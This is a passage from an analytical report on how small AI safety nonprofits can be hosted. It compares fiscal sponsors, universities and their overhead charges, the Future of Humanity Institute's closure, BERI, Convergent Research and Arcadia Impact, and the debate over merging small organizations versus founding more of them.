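The small tasks took more time than either team had expected. Sentient Futures had to open bank accounts and copy its files, passwords and contact lists to new systems. It also had to reapply for nonprofit discounts on software, some of which require the organization to be listed in a public IRS register, which can take another month or two. Some funders were unsure whether the two groups were still one organization. Hive had added to the confusion by advertising the program's jobs under its own brand. The teams eventually paid attention to which organization's shirt people wore at events.

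The same account suggests that many groups could finish in three to five months:

| Month | Work |
|---|---|
| 0 | Make the decision and agree on it with the team |
| 1 | Write a transition plan and warn funders and partners |
| 1–3 | Separate accounts and software, open a bank account, apply for charitable status |
| 2–4 | Change the website and announce the separation |
| 3–5 | Finish the handover and transfer the remaining money |

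This timetable is optimistic for an American team without charitable status, because the IRS takes half a year to process an application. The team could separate everything else in five months but would still need a sponsor to receive some grants. It could save time by applying before it tells its sponsor that it is leaving, although the sponsor may reasonably be annoyed to learn of this later.

The account also advises splitting a program from its host as soon as their purposes clearly differ, because shared systems become harder to separate as the program grows. Effective Ventures waited until it had eleven projects in two countries, with about a hundred employees in the British charity alone.

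### The case for a better sponsor

Despite the failure of Effective Ventures, Robinson saw real demand for a sponsor in effective altruism and thought it would probably be good if someone set one up responsibly, though he warned that this is difficult to do well. Even during the crisis, some project leaders told him that joining had been the right choice, and outside organizations kept asking to join. He preferred a new organization to a reformed Effective Ventures, partly because a new one might avoid parallel boards and chief executives. He also wanted sponsors to decide how much risk they will accept and to tell projects before they join.

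Elizabeth guessed that sponsorship makes sense for short projects and as a starting point for new organizations, but not for several large ones together. Among the sponsors that take AI safety projects, SparkWell comes closest to this because it limits sponsorship to two years. A time limit keeps the sponsor from accumulating large organizations, but it also forces small teams that are happy with their sponsor to take on their own administration or find another host.

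## Universities and research institutes as hosts

A small team can also join a university or another research institution. Besides payroll and accounting, such a host can offer research posts, doctoral students, a name that officials recognize, computing facilities and sometimes visa sponsorship. American universities, for example, are exempt from the annual H-1B cap.

In return, the team has to follow the host's rules on hiring, pay and spending. A fiscal sponsor has rules too, but it exists to serve its projects and usually gets part of its income from their fees. A university has to treat thousands of other staff consistently, so it rarely changes its procedures for a group of five.

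### What a university takes from a grant

Universities charge most research grants for indirect costs, such as buildings, libraries and the offices that handle contracts and accounts. The charge is a percentage of direct costs, which are the project's own salaries, travel and other spending. American universities negotiate their rates with the federal government, and large research universities commonly charge between 50% and 65%.

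Hosts may also charge overhead on private grants. Berkeley Lab, which the University of California runs for the US government, applies its overhead to all the money it spends, including philanthropy, according to *What is philanthropic support?* But many private funders limit the overhead they will pay. The Foresight Institute, for example, caps it at 10%. In 2025 several federal agencies tried to impose a 15% cap on universities, but courts blocked them.

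Suppose a funder gives a university group $500,000 to cover direct and indirect costs, and the university's full indirect rate is 55%. Each dollar of research uses $1.55 of the grant, so the group can spend $500,000 ÷ 1.55, or about $323,000, on research. The table compares this with what the group could spend under two caps on indirect costs, each set as a percentage of direct costs. It uses the earlier figure of $144,000 a year for one researcher.

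| | Full rate of 55% | Cap of 15% | Cap of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct research spending | $323,000 | $435,000 | $455,000 |
| Indirect cost charge | $177,000 | $65,000 | $45,000 |
| Researchers the group can pay for a year | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| University's shortfall against its full rate | $0 | $174,000 | $205,000 |

A 10% cap on overhead frees enough money for almost one more researcher, but leaves the university $205,000 short of what it says the work costs. The university may accept this, since it would have most of the buildings and staff anyway. It may also be slow to provide administrative help for grants that lose it money.

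A 55% rate usually covers the group's offices, so it is less extreme than it looks next to a fiscal sponsor's fee. By comparison, the imaginary four-person nonprofit's overhead was 32% of direct costs in its first year.

The charge can also give a team a reason to buy a server even when renting would suit the research better, because American universities normally exempt expensive equipment but not rented cloud services. At the full rate, spending $100,000 of the grant on a GPU server raises the group's total direct spending from $323,000 to $358,000.

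### The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the risks from advanced AI. The university set it up for three years, but it lasted nineteen. The fullest administrative history is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, who worked there as a researcher, warns that it is neither complete nor unbiased.

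At first, FHI's main problem was money. It had only three paid researchers besides its director, and sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Members of the faculty sat on its appointment panels, so it also needed to hire people whose work made sense to other academics.

FHI later had trouble spending its money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. A large part remained unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring. Even small grants took a lot of work to receive. Sandberg reports that one took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it, which is about 26 hours of work at five minutes per email.

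The university's rules also made it nearly impossible for FHI to appoint senior researchers from disciplines outside philosophy or people without a conventional academic background. This is a serious limit for an AI safety group, which may want a software engineer more than another philosopher. Dismissing staff was also almost impossible, so FHI offered two- or three-year contracts and extended roughly 30% of them.

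FHI still grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020, the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising. The institute lost its lead researchers and most of its promising junior ones, and from 2022 it could not update its website. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024. Because FHI had hired people on short contracts, which let it take chances on unusual candidates, the faculty could close it without dismissing anyone.

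Oxford has said little about its reasons. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that the university had "taken the difficult decision" to close the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty, a phrase that Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* repeats. Cherwell also discussed the fraud case against FTX's founder and a controversy over Bostrom. Both became public more than two years after the freeze began, so they can't have caused it, though they may have affected the decision to close the institute.

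Sandberg accepts part of the blame. FHI invested too little in its relationship with the faculty and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. It also kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. A different institute might have managed the relationship better, but no group can guarantee that its faculty will keep approving its staff positions.

Being part of Oxford also helped FHI. It won a €2 million grant from the European Research Council, funded doctoral students across the university, and sent researchers to speak to the British and European parliaments, all of which would have been harder for an unknown nonprofit. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom called Oxford "the big creaky wheel" but wrote that its inefficiency left hiding places where fragile things could grow.

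Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up a program on AI governance, which became the institute's largest team. In 2021, before FHI closed, the team left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became GovAI. It later operated under Effective Ventures before becoming independent, so it had three legal homes in about seven years. In 2025 GovAI took in its largest group of year-long visitors and offered co-working space in a new London office. The team's success outside Oxford suggests the university had been holding it back, although funding for AI governance also grew in those years.

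### BERI: buying and hiring for university groups

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) lets researchers keep their university posts while avoiding some of the university's procedures. BERI, a separate charity founded in 2017, uses money from its own donors to buy goods and employ people for university groups, and charges the groups nothing. BERI says common requests include equipment, software, food, expert research help and an Uber account for travel.

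If a professor needs a programmer for three months, the university may have to create a post, advertise it and fit the salary into its pay scale. BERI can instead sign a contract with the programmer and pay the invoices. The money never enters the university's accounts, so the university normally adds no indirect cost charge.

BERI's early work for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley followed this pattern. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes a 2017 grant of $403,890 for BERI to hire contractors and part-time employees to help the center. A further $705,000 in 2019 included a year of support for machine learning researchers BERI had hired, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

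Funders can also split a project's money between BERI and the university. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a total of $380,800 to the University of Chicago and BERI for a student research fellowship on AI and other existential risks. Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago* lists the university's share as about $245,000, which leaves roughly $136,000 for BERI.

Demand has grown quickly. BERI worked with 14 university collaborations in January 2022 and 37 groups two years later. BERI (2024) reported that in 2023 it took on twice as many new collaborators as in any earlier year, although its full-time core staff had only just grown from one person to two. Open Philanthropy then recommended $70,000 to enlarge the 2024 intake. By 2026 BERI had supported more than 150 groups and projects, and it now also offers fiscal sponsorship.

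The best evidence of results is a survey that BERI sent to 58 people in January 2022. The 28 who replied estimated, on average, that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or with more effort. Only one of the 23 people who answered a question about harm said that BERI had made any of their projects slower or harder.

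These figures probably overstate BERI's value. BERI chose whom to ask, favoring people it had helped recently, and more than half did not reply. Researchers who receive a free service also have little reason to criticize it. Even so, it is believable that BERI mostly saved groups time and sometimes made possible things the university would not do. One respondent lost access to BERI after changing organizations and had to move operations elsewhere.

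BERI spent $6.95 million in 2023 and had 30 employees, according to the tax return data in Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. More than half of the spending, $3.7 million, went on the training program MATS, whose two co-directors were on BERI's payroll. BERI was therefore already hosting a large program as well as serving universities.

BERI's management costs were $743,000, including $390,000 in grant money it returned. The remaining $353,000 equals about 6% of program spending. That percentage isn't directly comparable to a sponsor's fee, since BERI counts much of its staff's work for university groups as program spending. The service also depends on donors. In 2024 BERI spent $1.8 million more than it received, and its net assets fell to $4.3 million.

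### Convergent Research

Independent research institutes can host teams without a university's faculties and pay scales. Convergent Research, an American nonprofit founded in 2021, sets up focused research organizations (FROs), teams that each build a particular scientific tool or dataset for public use. These projects typically need too much engineering for a university laboratory and earn too little for a start-up. The FROs work in fields including brain mapping, ocean carbon and software for mathematics. Convergent Research isn't an AI safety organization, but its funders include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

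Convergent Research looks for a technical bottleneck, then brings founders and funders together to design a team around it. Its *About us* page reports almost $400 million from more than 30 funders and almost a dozen subsidiary focused research organizations (FROs), which it continues to help with operations and governance. Its chief executive, Adam Marblestone, described Convergent Research to FAS, a science policy organization, as both an incubator and a parent organization.

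The tax filings in ProPublica's *Convergent Research Inc* show how quickly it grew.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.3 million | $100.2 million | $72.4 million |
| Expenses | $6.5 million | $30.2 million | $47.5 million |
| Net assets at year end | $4.8 million | $74.6 million | $96.1 million |

Divided among ten FROs, Convergent Research's 2024 expenses would average $4.75 million each, several times the budget of a typical small AI safety group. The filing lists the chief executives of two FROs, Cultivarium and EVE Bio, among Convergent Research's own paid staff. It also lists a general counsel, whose pay and benefits came to about $443,000, or roughly $44,000 per FRO and 0.9% of total expenses. Ten large teams can easily share that cost, which a five-person charity could not justify on its own.

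Convergent Research seems to have avoided Effective Ventures' mistake of hiring lawyers too late. Its teams also have more in common, because it helps to design each one. But Convergent Research is only five years old, and little evidence is available on how its teams leave. AllMind's *NSF Wants To Supercharge FROs* mentions "early spinouts", which could mean companies based on an FRO's technology rather than FROs that became independent.

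The model is spreading to Britain, where Convergent Research and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, launched two focused research organizations (FROs), Meridial and Echo Labs, in April 2026 (Convergent Research, 2026). ARIA is providing £21 million for the pair, according to BriefGlance's *UK Unveils New Frontier for Science with ARIA-Backed Research Hubs* (2026). An AI safety funder could copy the arrangement, but a parent organization is worth its cost only if several teams are ready to join.

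### Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact in London is closer in size to most AI safety groups. It runs several programs under one charity, mostly to train people and help them find careers. The programs include LASR Labs for technical research, a remote engineering task force, and the Orion Initiative for people interested in AI governance.

Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact EA and AI group support in London* records a grant of £1,256,600, about $1.6 million, for an office, effective altruism groups and AI safety projects including LASR Labs. One grant application therefore covered work for which separate charities would have needed several.

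LASR Labs uses two kinds of host: Arcadia Impact is the program's legal home, and LISA provides the desks. According to Arcadia Impact, participants work full-time in teams of three or four with an experienced supervisor and write a research paper.

Charity law limits what Arcadia Impact can host. According to the Charity Commission's *Arcadia Impact*, it became a registered charity in February 2025, with the purpose of educating the public about catastrophic and global risks, particularly from AI. A training program fits this purpose easily, but confidential research for an AI company might not, even if it were useful for safety.

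### Who decides, and what happens in a dispute

A team leader's authority depends mostly on who employs the staff and who holds the money. The entries for Convergent Research and Arcadia Impact below are based mainly on their legal form, and each host may delegate more authority in practice.

| Host | Hiring | Spending | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | The leader proposes, and the faculty or university approves | The university holds the grant and applies its purchasing rules | Researchers normally decide |
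| BERI alongside a university | The leader asks for help, and BERI employs or contracts the person | BERI approves and pays for each request | Researchers normally decide |
| Convergent Research | The FRO's leader chooses staff under the parent's employment rules | The FRO has its own budget, with central oversight | The FRO's goals usually require public results |
| Arcadia Impact | The program's leader works under the charity's management | The charity's trustees have the final say | The charity can set rules for its programs |

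Universities give researchers the most freedom over what they publish but perhaps the least over whom they hire. This suits a senior academic who works mainly with doctoral students, but it suits a fast-growing team of engineers badly, because they need to hire many people before their research question goes out of date.

If a university disagrees with a team it hosts, it can usually stop a project just by leaving a vacancy unapproved. The team can't easily take its grant elsewhere, because the university holds the money and both the university and the funder normally have to agree to a transfer. The Future of Humanity Institute had a generous funder but still could not spend much of the money it had received.

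A disagreement with BERI harms a group much less, because the researchers lose a service but keep their jobs and university grants. At Convergent Research or Arcadia Impact, the team's leader is normally an employee, so the parent organization's board can ultimately replace the leader or close the team. Restricted funds give the team some protection.

The best time to settle these questions is before the first grant arrives. A team joining a university can ask for a written list of approved posts, a deadline for decisions on new ones, and the terms on which a grant could move. Its funder can pay in yearly installments, so that a hiring freeze doesn't tie up several years of funding. The funder can also send part of the budget to BERI, as Open Philanthropy did for the Chicago fellowship, which would let the group keep hiring contractors while the university decides.

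## What a shared back office does not fix

A team that joins a sponsor, a research hub or a university gets administrative help but remains small. Ozzie Gooen, who moved his own institute to a sponsor, argued in 2023 that this solves only part of the problem, because a field made up of tiny organizations is also badly managed. He wrote the argument quickly and asked readers to treat it very skeptically.

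### Four losses in management

A large organization can start a project quickly by moving people from other teams. Gooen gives the example of Amazon, which built the first version of Prime in under two months, largely because Jeff Bezos could assign the right people to it. Nobody has that authority over ten separate charities. An employee who wants to try a different team usually has to resign and apply for a new job, which Gooen thought could take two to six months or more. The heads of small organizations are even harder to move, because many hold the relationship with the main funder.

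Small organizations also rely on boards for oversight that managers provide in larger ones. Managers usually work full time for pay and answer to someone above them. Board members mostly fit the job around other work and have no supervisor, and the team they oversee has often chosen them.

The quality of administration varies too. Gooen spent months working out which accountants to hire and how his institute should make payments. Other founders have to learn the same things, and some learn them better than others.

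Finally, failing projects close slowly. A funder that has lost faith in a team tends to suggest politely that it try elsewhere, and the team may go through one or two more funding rounds, each lasting two to six months, before it cuts staff. The imaginary four-person nonprofit, with a payroll of $48,000 a month, would spend $96,000 to $576,000 on pay after the first refusal. Some of that money still buys useful research, and sometimes the second funder is right to say yes. But a manager in a larger organization could end the project within weeks and give its researchers other work.

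| Loss | Fiscal sponsor (Model A) | Shared office | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can't move between teams | Partly solved: staff share an employer, but each team has its own leader and grants | Barely: people hear about openings | Solved if grants allow it |
| Part-time boards replace managers | Partly: the sponsor's board and staff oversee finances but rarely the research | Not solved | Solved if the new organization has good managers |
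| Administration is uneven | Mostly solved | Solved only for the workplace | Solved if the new organization is well run |
| Failing projects close slowly | Partly: there is no legal entity to dissolve, but the team and its funders still decide when to stop | Not solved | Solved if managers are willing to close a team |

A merger doesn't automatically let managers move staff between projects. One commenter on Gooen's post imagined 20 tiny organizations becoming projects of a single large one, with 75% of the money restricted to particular projects and the rest paying for shared costs such as management and legal work. Managers would have almost no money to move. Staff could switch projects only if the new project had funds to pay for their time, or if a donor agreed to lift a restriction.

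If small groups merged, funders would have to change how they give. An executive at Rethink Priorities commented that most funders other than Open Philanthropy seemed unwilling to make the multi-year commitments a large organization needs. Without longer and less restricted grants, a merged organization could easily have a large payroll and the same uncertainty about next year's funding.

### The case for more organizations

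Marius Hobbhahn, who had just started Apollo Research, argued in the same year that AI safety needed many more organizations. He accepted that joining an existing organization is normally wiser than founding one, but said that existing groups were turning away people who could have done useful work. He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as places. The lower figure counts people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one also includes those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring.

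If nobody else will hire these people for safety work, the field loses little when a new organization hires them, even if it fails. They might otherwise have done no safety work, or joined a company team that makes AI more powerful. After working there, they can apply elsewhere with more experience. Independent research is a poor substitute for a job at an organization, because few people with a family or an established career will live from one small grant to the next.

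Hobbhahn's argument also depends on speed. To match the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program, the field would have to grow roughly a thousandfold. Hobbhahn wanted it to grow tenfold every two years and thought a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth only about every four years. Actual growth has been much slower. At the 21% a year that McAleese fitted to technical staff, tenfold growth takes 12 years.

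Hobbhahn favors founding more AI safety organizations despite the usual objections. Good research leaders are scarce, but Hobbhahn argues that people learn to lead by trying and that a new group can begin by extending someone else's work. Before founding Apollo, Hobbhahn worried that operations would be a bottleneck, but found plenty of good candidates and outside help, including fiscal sponsors. A shared back office strengthens the case for more organizations by making each one cheaper to start, but it may also worsen the fragmentation that Gooen dislikes.

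The estimate of 2 to 20 is the weakest part of the argument. Hobbhahn had no solid method and relied on impressions from Apollo's hiring round and from rejections elsewhere. Rejections overstate how many people are turned away, because the same people apply to several groups. If 100 people each apply to five organizations and 20 of them find jobs, up to 480 applications end without a hire, but only 80 people are left without a job offer.

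Magdalena Wache wrote in reply to Hobbhahn that expanding existing organizations had once seemed better, since they already had managers and operations staff and more people could work together. Talking with people at a few AI safety groups changed Wache's mind. Large organizations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, growth reduces overhead less than one might expect, and one team's mistakes can damage the reputation of the others.

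Merging small teams can increase the amount of coordination they need. Ten separate teams of four contain 60 pairs of colleagues, six in each team, while a single group of 40 contains 780. No sensible organization would ask everyone to consult everyone else, and if only the ten team leaders consulted each other, the total would be 60 + 45 = 105 pairs. A merger can therefore limit coordination by leaving the teams mostly alone, but it then gives up much of the flexibility that Gooen wants.

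Commenters on Gooen's post added that founders and early employees work much harder because the organization feels like their own. Gooen replied that he would be less motivated in a mediocre organization, but one with useful resources and enough freedom could suit him well. He began the work that became his institute while at the Future of Humanity Institute. He liked much about being there but left largely because Oxford was a poor place for programming projects, and he later found working in a tiny team isolating.

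Small organizations can offer better job security in one respect. The staff of a two-person charity with a one-year grant and six months of reserves know that it can probably last 18 months. Inside a larger organization, the same two people could lose their project whenever a manager stopped believing in it. But the manager of a small organization said that such groups struggle to offer parental leave, stable employment or a career path, which puts off many good candidates.

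### Lessons from companies

Gooen thought large technology companies turn talent into market value more efficiently than startups do. As evidence, he noted that companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator had reached a combined value of $600 billion since 2005, while Apple alone had grown from $30 billion to $2.7 trillion.

This is a poor comparison because it uses one of the most successful companies in history, chosen with hindsight, and leaves out the large companies that shrank. It also compares dollars gained without accounting for how much each side started with. Apple's value rose 90-fold, but a commenter pointed out that Airbnb's had risen about 46,000-fold, from $1.8 million when Y Combinator invested to $83 billion. Airbnb is an equally selective example, so a fairer test would compare all of Y Combinator's companies with large companies in general. The commenter had found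 in earlier work that Y Combinator's companies grew substantially faster than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

Market value is a distant measure of success for a research charity, and inventors' output is a slightly closer one. Another commenter quoted a 2023 paper by the economists Akcigit and Goldschlag, who found that inventors hired by established companies earned 12.6% more than those hired by young ones, but that their innovative output fell by 6% to 11%. Gooen doubted the result, arguing that large companies could easily decentralize if that made people more productive. His reply assumes that large companies notice and fix such problems, which is part of what he needed to show.

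His comparison with large nonprofits is also weak. Gooen argued that Effective Ventures could not have been too big, because it had perhaps 100 employees while the Gates Foundation had about 1,600 and the American Civil Liberties Union had 1,155. Staff numbers are a poor measure of how hard an organization is to run. Effective Ventures failed after years without a chief executive, so its failure is only weak evidence against large organizations with proper management.

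### The field since 2023

Since 2023, some existing organizations have grown considerably, including Redwood Research, Epoch AI and FAR AI. FAR AI, which runs FAR.Labs, obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. It planned to use part of the money to enlarge its technical research team. Existing groups can therefore absorb more people than they did in 2023, at least when funders make large commitments.

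Some funders still want more organizations. In the 2026 announcement of its Transformative AI Fund, which also asked for donations, EA Funds argued that the field had plenty of programs for finding and training people but far fewer ways to start organizations. It expected a large increase in donations and feared there would be too few good places to spend them. EA Funds and Hobbhahn both recommend funding more founders, though Hobbhahn's concern was people without jobs.

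The new fund's grants will typically be below $150,000. The four-person nonprofit described earlier would have nearly fixed first-year costs of about $81,000, more than half of a grant that size. Most of the fund's new organizations will therefore need a sponsor or another host, or will have to manage with very little administration.

Gooen accepted one version of this strategy, in which funders back many small teams to find out which ones deserve to grow. They would have to say so from the start, encourage the good teams to expand and quickly stop funding the others. He did not think funders in effective altruism were doing this. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal, which fits with backing many teams. Ending support for a team that is doing decent but unremarkable work is harder.

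### EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism

Mergers are common among companies but rare among charities. Gooen suggested that one reason is that executives who lose power in a company merger often receive large payouts, which charities can't easily offer. He also declined to name groups that should merge, for fear of upsetting them. A commenter who spent ten minutes looking for merger candidates in a list of organizations found fewer than expected, though the list left out most small AI safety groups.

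The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and EA Funds merged in July 2025, as Effective Ventures was closing. They had already been a single project between 2017 and 2020. CEA's *EA Funds and CEA are merging* gives two main reasons for the merger: grantmaking and fundraising fitted CEA's plan to coordinate and strengthen effective altruism, and EA Funds was more likely to survive inside CEA than alone because running a grantmaker in several countries is so difficult.

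They also expected that CEA would have less attention for its other work and that projects competing with CEA might find it harder to get grants. Donations to each of the four funds stayed restricted to that fund, so the merger created no common pool of grant money. The transition also forced a two-month pause in processing new grants, so anyone who applied after May 9 had to wait until at least August.

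The merger's early results were mixed. The Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined, but its full-time head seems to have started before the merger. Its growth therefore supports Gooen's preference for full-time managers more than it supports merging. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) wants to repeat the fund's success by giving the other three funds full-time heads, but those funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, continued in "maintenance mode" while CEA looked for people to lead them.

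The Long-Term Future Fund mattered most to AI safety. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, many of them to new projects and individual researchers. Its managers made grants part-time and mostly did other work in the field. In 2026 they stepped down and closed the fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons. Other funders had entered the field, the managers had other valuable things to do, and the author thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop a deep understanding of the work.

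The author also described "institutional friction" inside CEA. Some of the most exciting grants went to individuals, for-profit companies, or work close to policy and advocacy, which created legal and reputational risks for the whole organization. Over time the author had begun "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". This closely matches Wache's warning about shared reputations. The merger probably did not create the problem, since Effective Ventures had already reviewed the fund's grants in a similar way, but it kept the fund inside an organization with many other programs to protect.

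CEA avoided the slow decline that Gooen described. The managers planned to direct about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and other projects, and about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund, which had a new full-time head. The old fund's reputation was harder to transfer. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that Giving What We Can could not rely on its evaluation of the old fund to judge the new one, because the team and scope had changed.

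### Resolution and teams inside other organizations

The main recent merger in AI safety had little to do with administration. Resolution, originally called Sequent, brought together Timaeus, a research nonprofit, and alignment researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, a core reason for merging was that different lines of research would influence each other if talented people worked in the same building and talked regularly. The two groups had already worked together, so they had some evidence that this would happen. It is too early to tell whether it has happened at Resolution.

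Timaeus also shows how the views of Hobbhahn and Gooen can fit together. It uses a mathematical approach called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. In 2023 Hobbhahn said early work on that approach was promising enough to deserve at least $500,000 for a year. The work grew in a small organization, and the researchers joined a larger one once they had results and collaborators. Funders could encourage more such mergers by offering a larger, longer grant to groups that already work well together.

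Gooen would rather see new projects start inside existing organizations. A team could try several ideas with the host's administrative help, and the host could find the team other work if the ideas failed. The team would become independent only if it had a strong reason, such as a job evaluating other organizations or unusual legal risk.

The Safe AI Forum, which runs international meetings on extreme risks from AI, followed a similar path. It began as a sponsored project at FAR AI and had become an independent nonprofit by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). FAR AI does its own research in the same field, so it could probably judge the project's work better than a general sponsor could.

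A team inside a larger organization is also easier to close for the wrong reasons. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power in 2023, then dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also disbanded a successor, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026 after 16 months. Some staff may have continued safety work elsewhere in the company, but no longer in a team with its own leader and purpose.

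Restricted grants give a team inside a nonprofit better protection than that, but they protect weak teams as well as strong ones. A funder could compromise by guaranteeing a new team's budget for its first 18 months, then letting the host reassign any money left.
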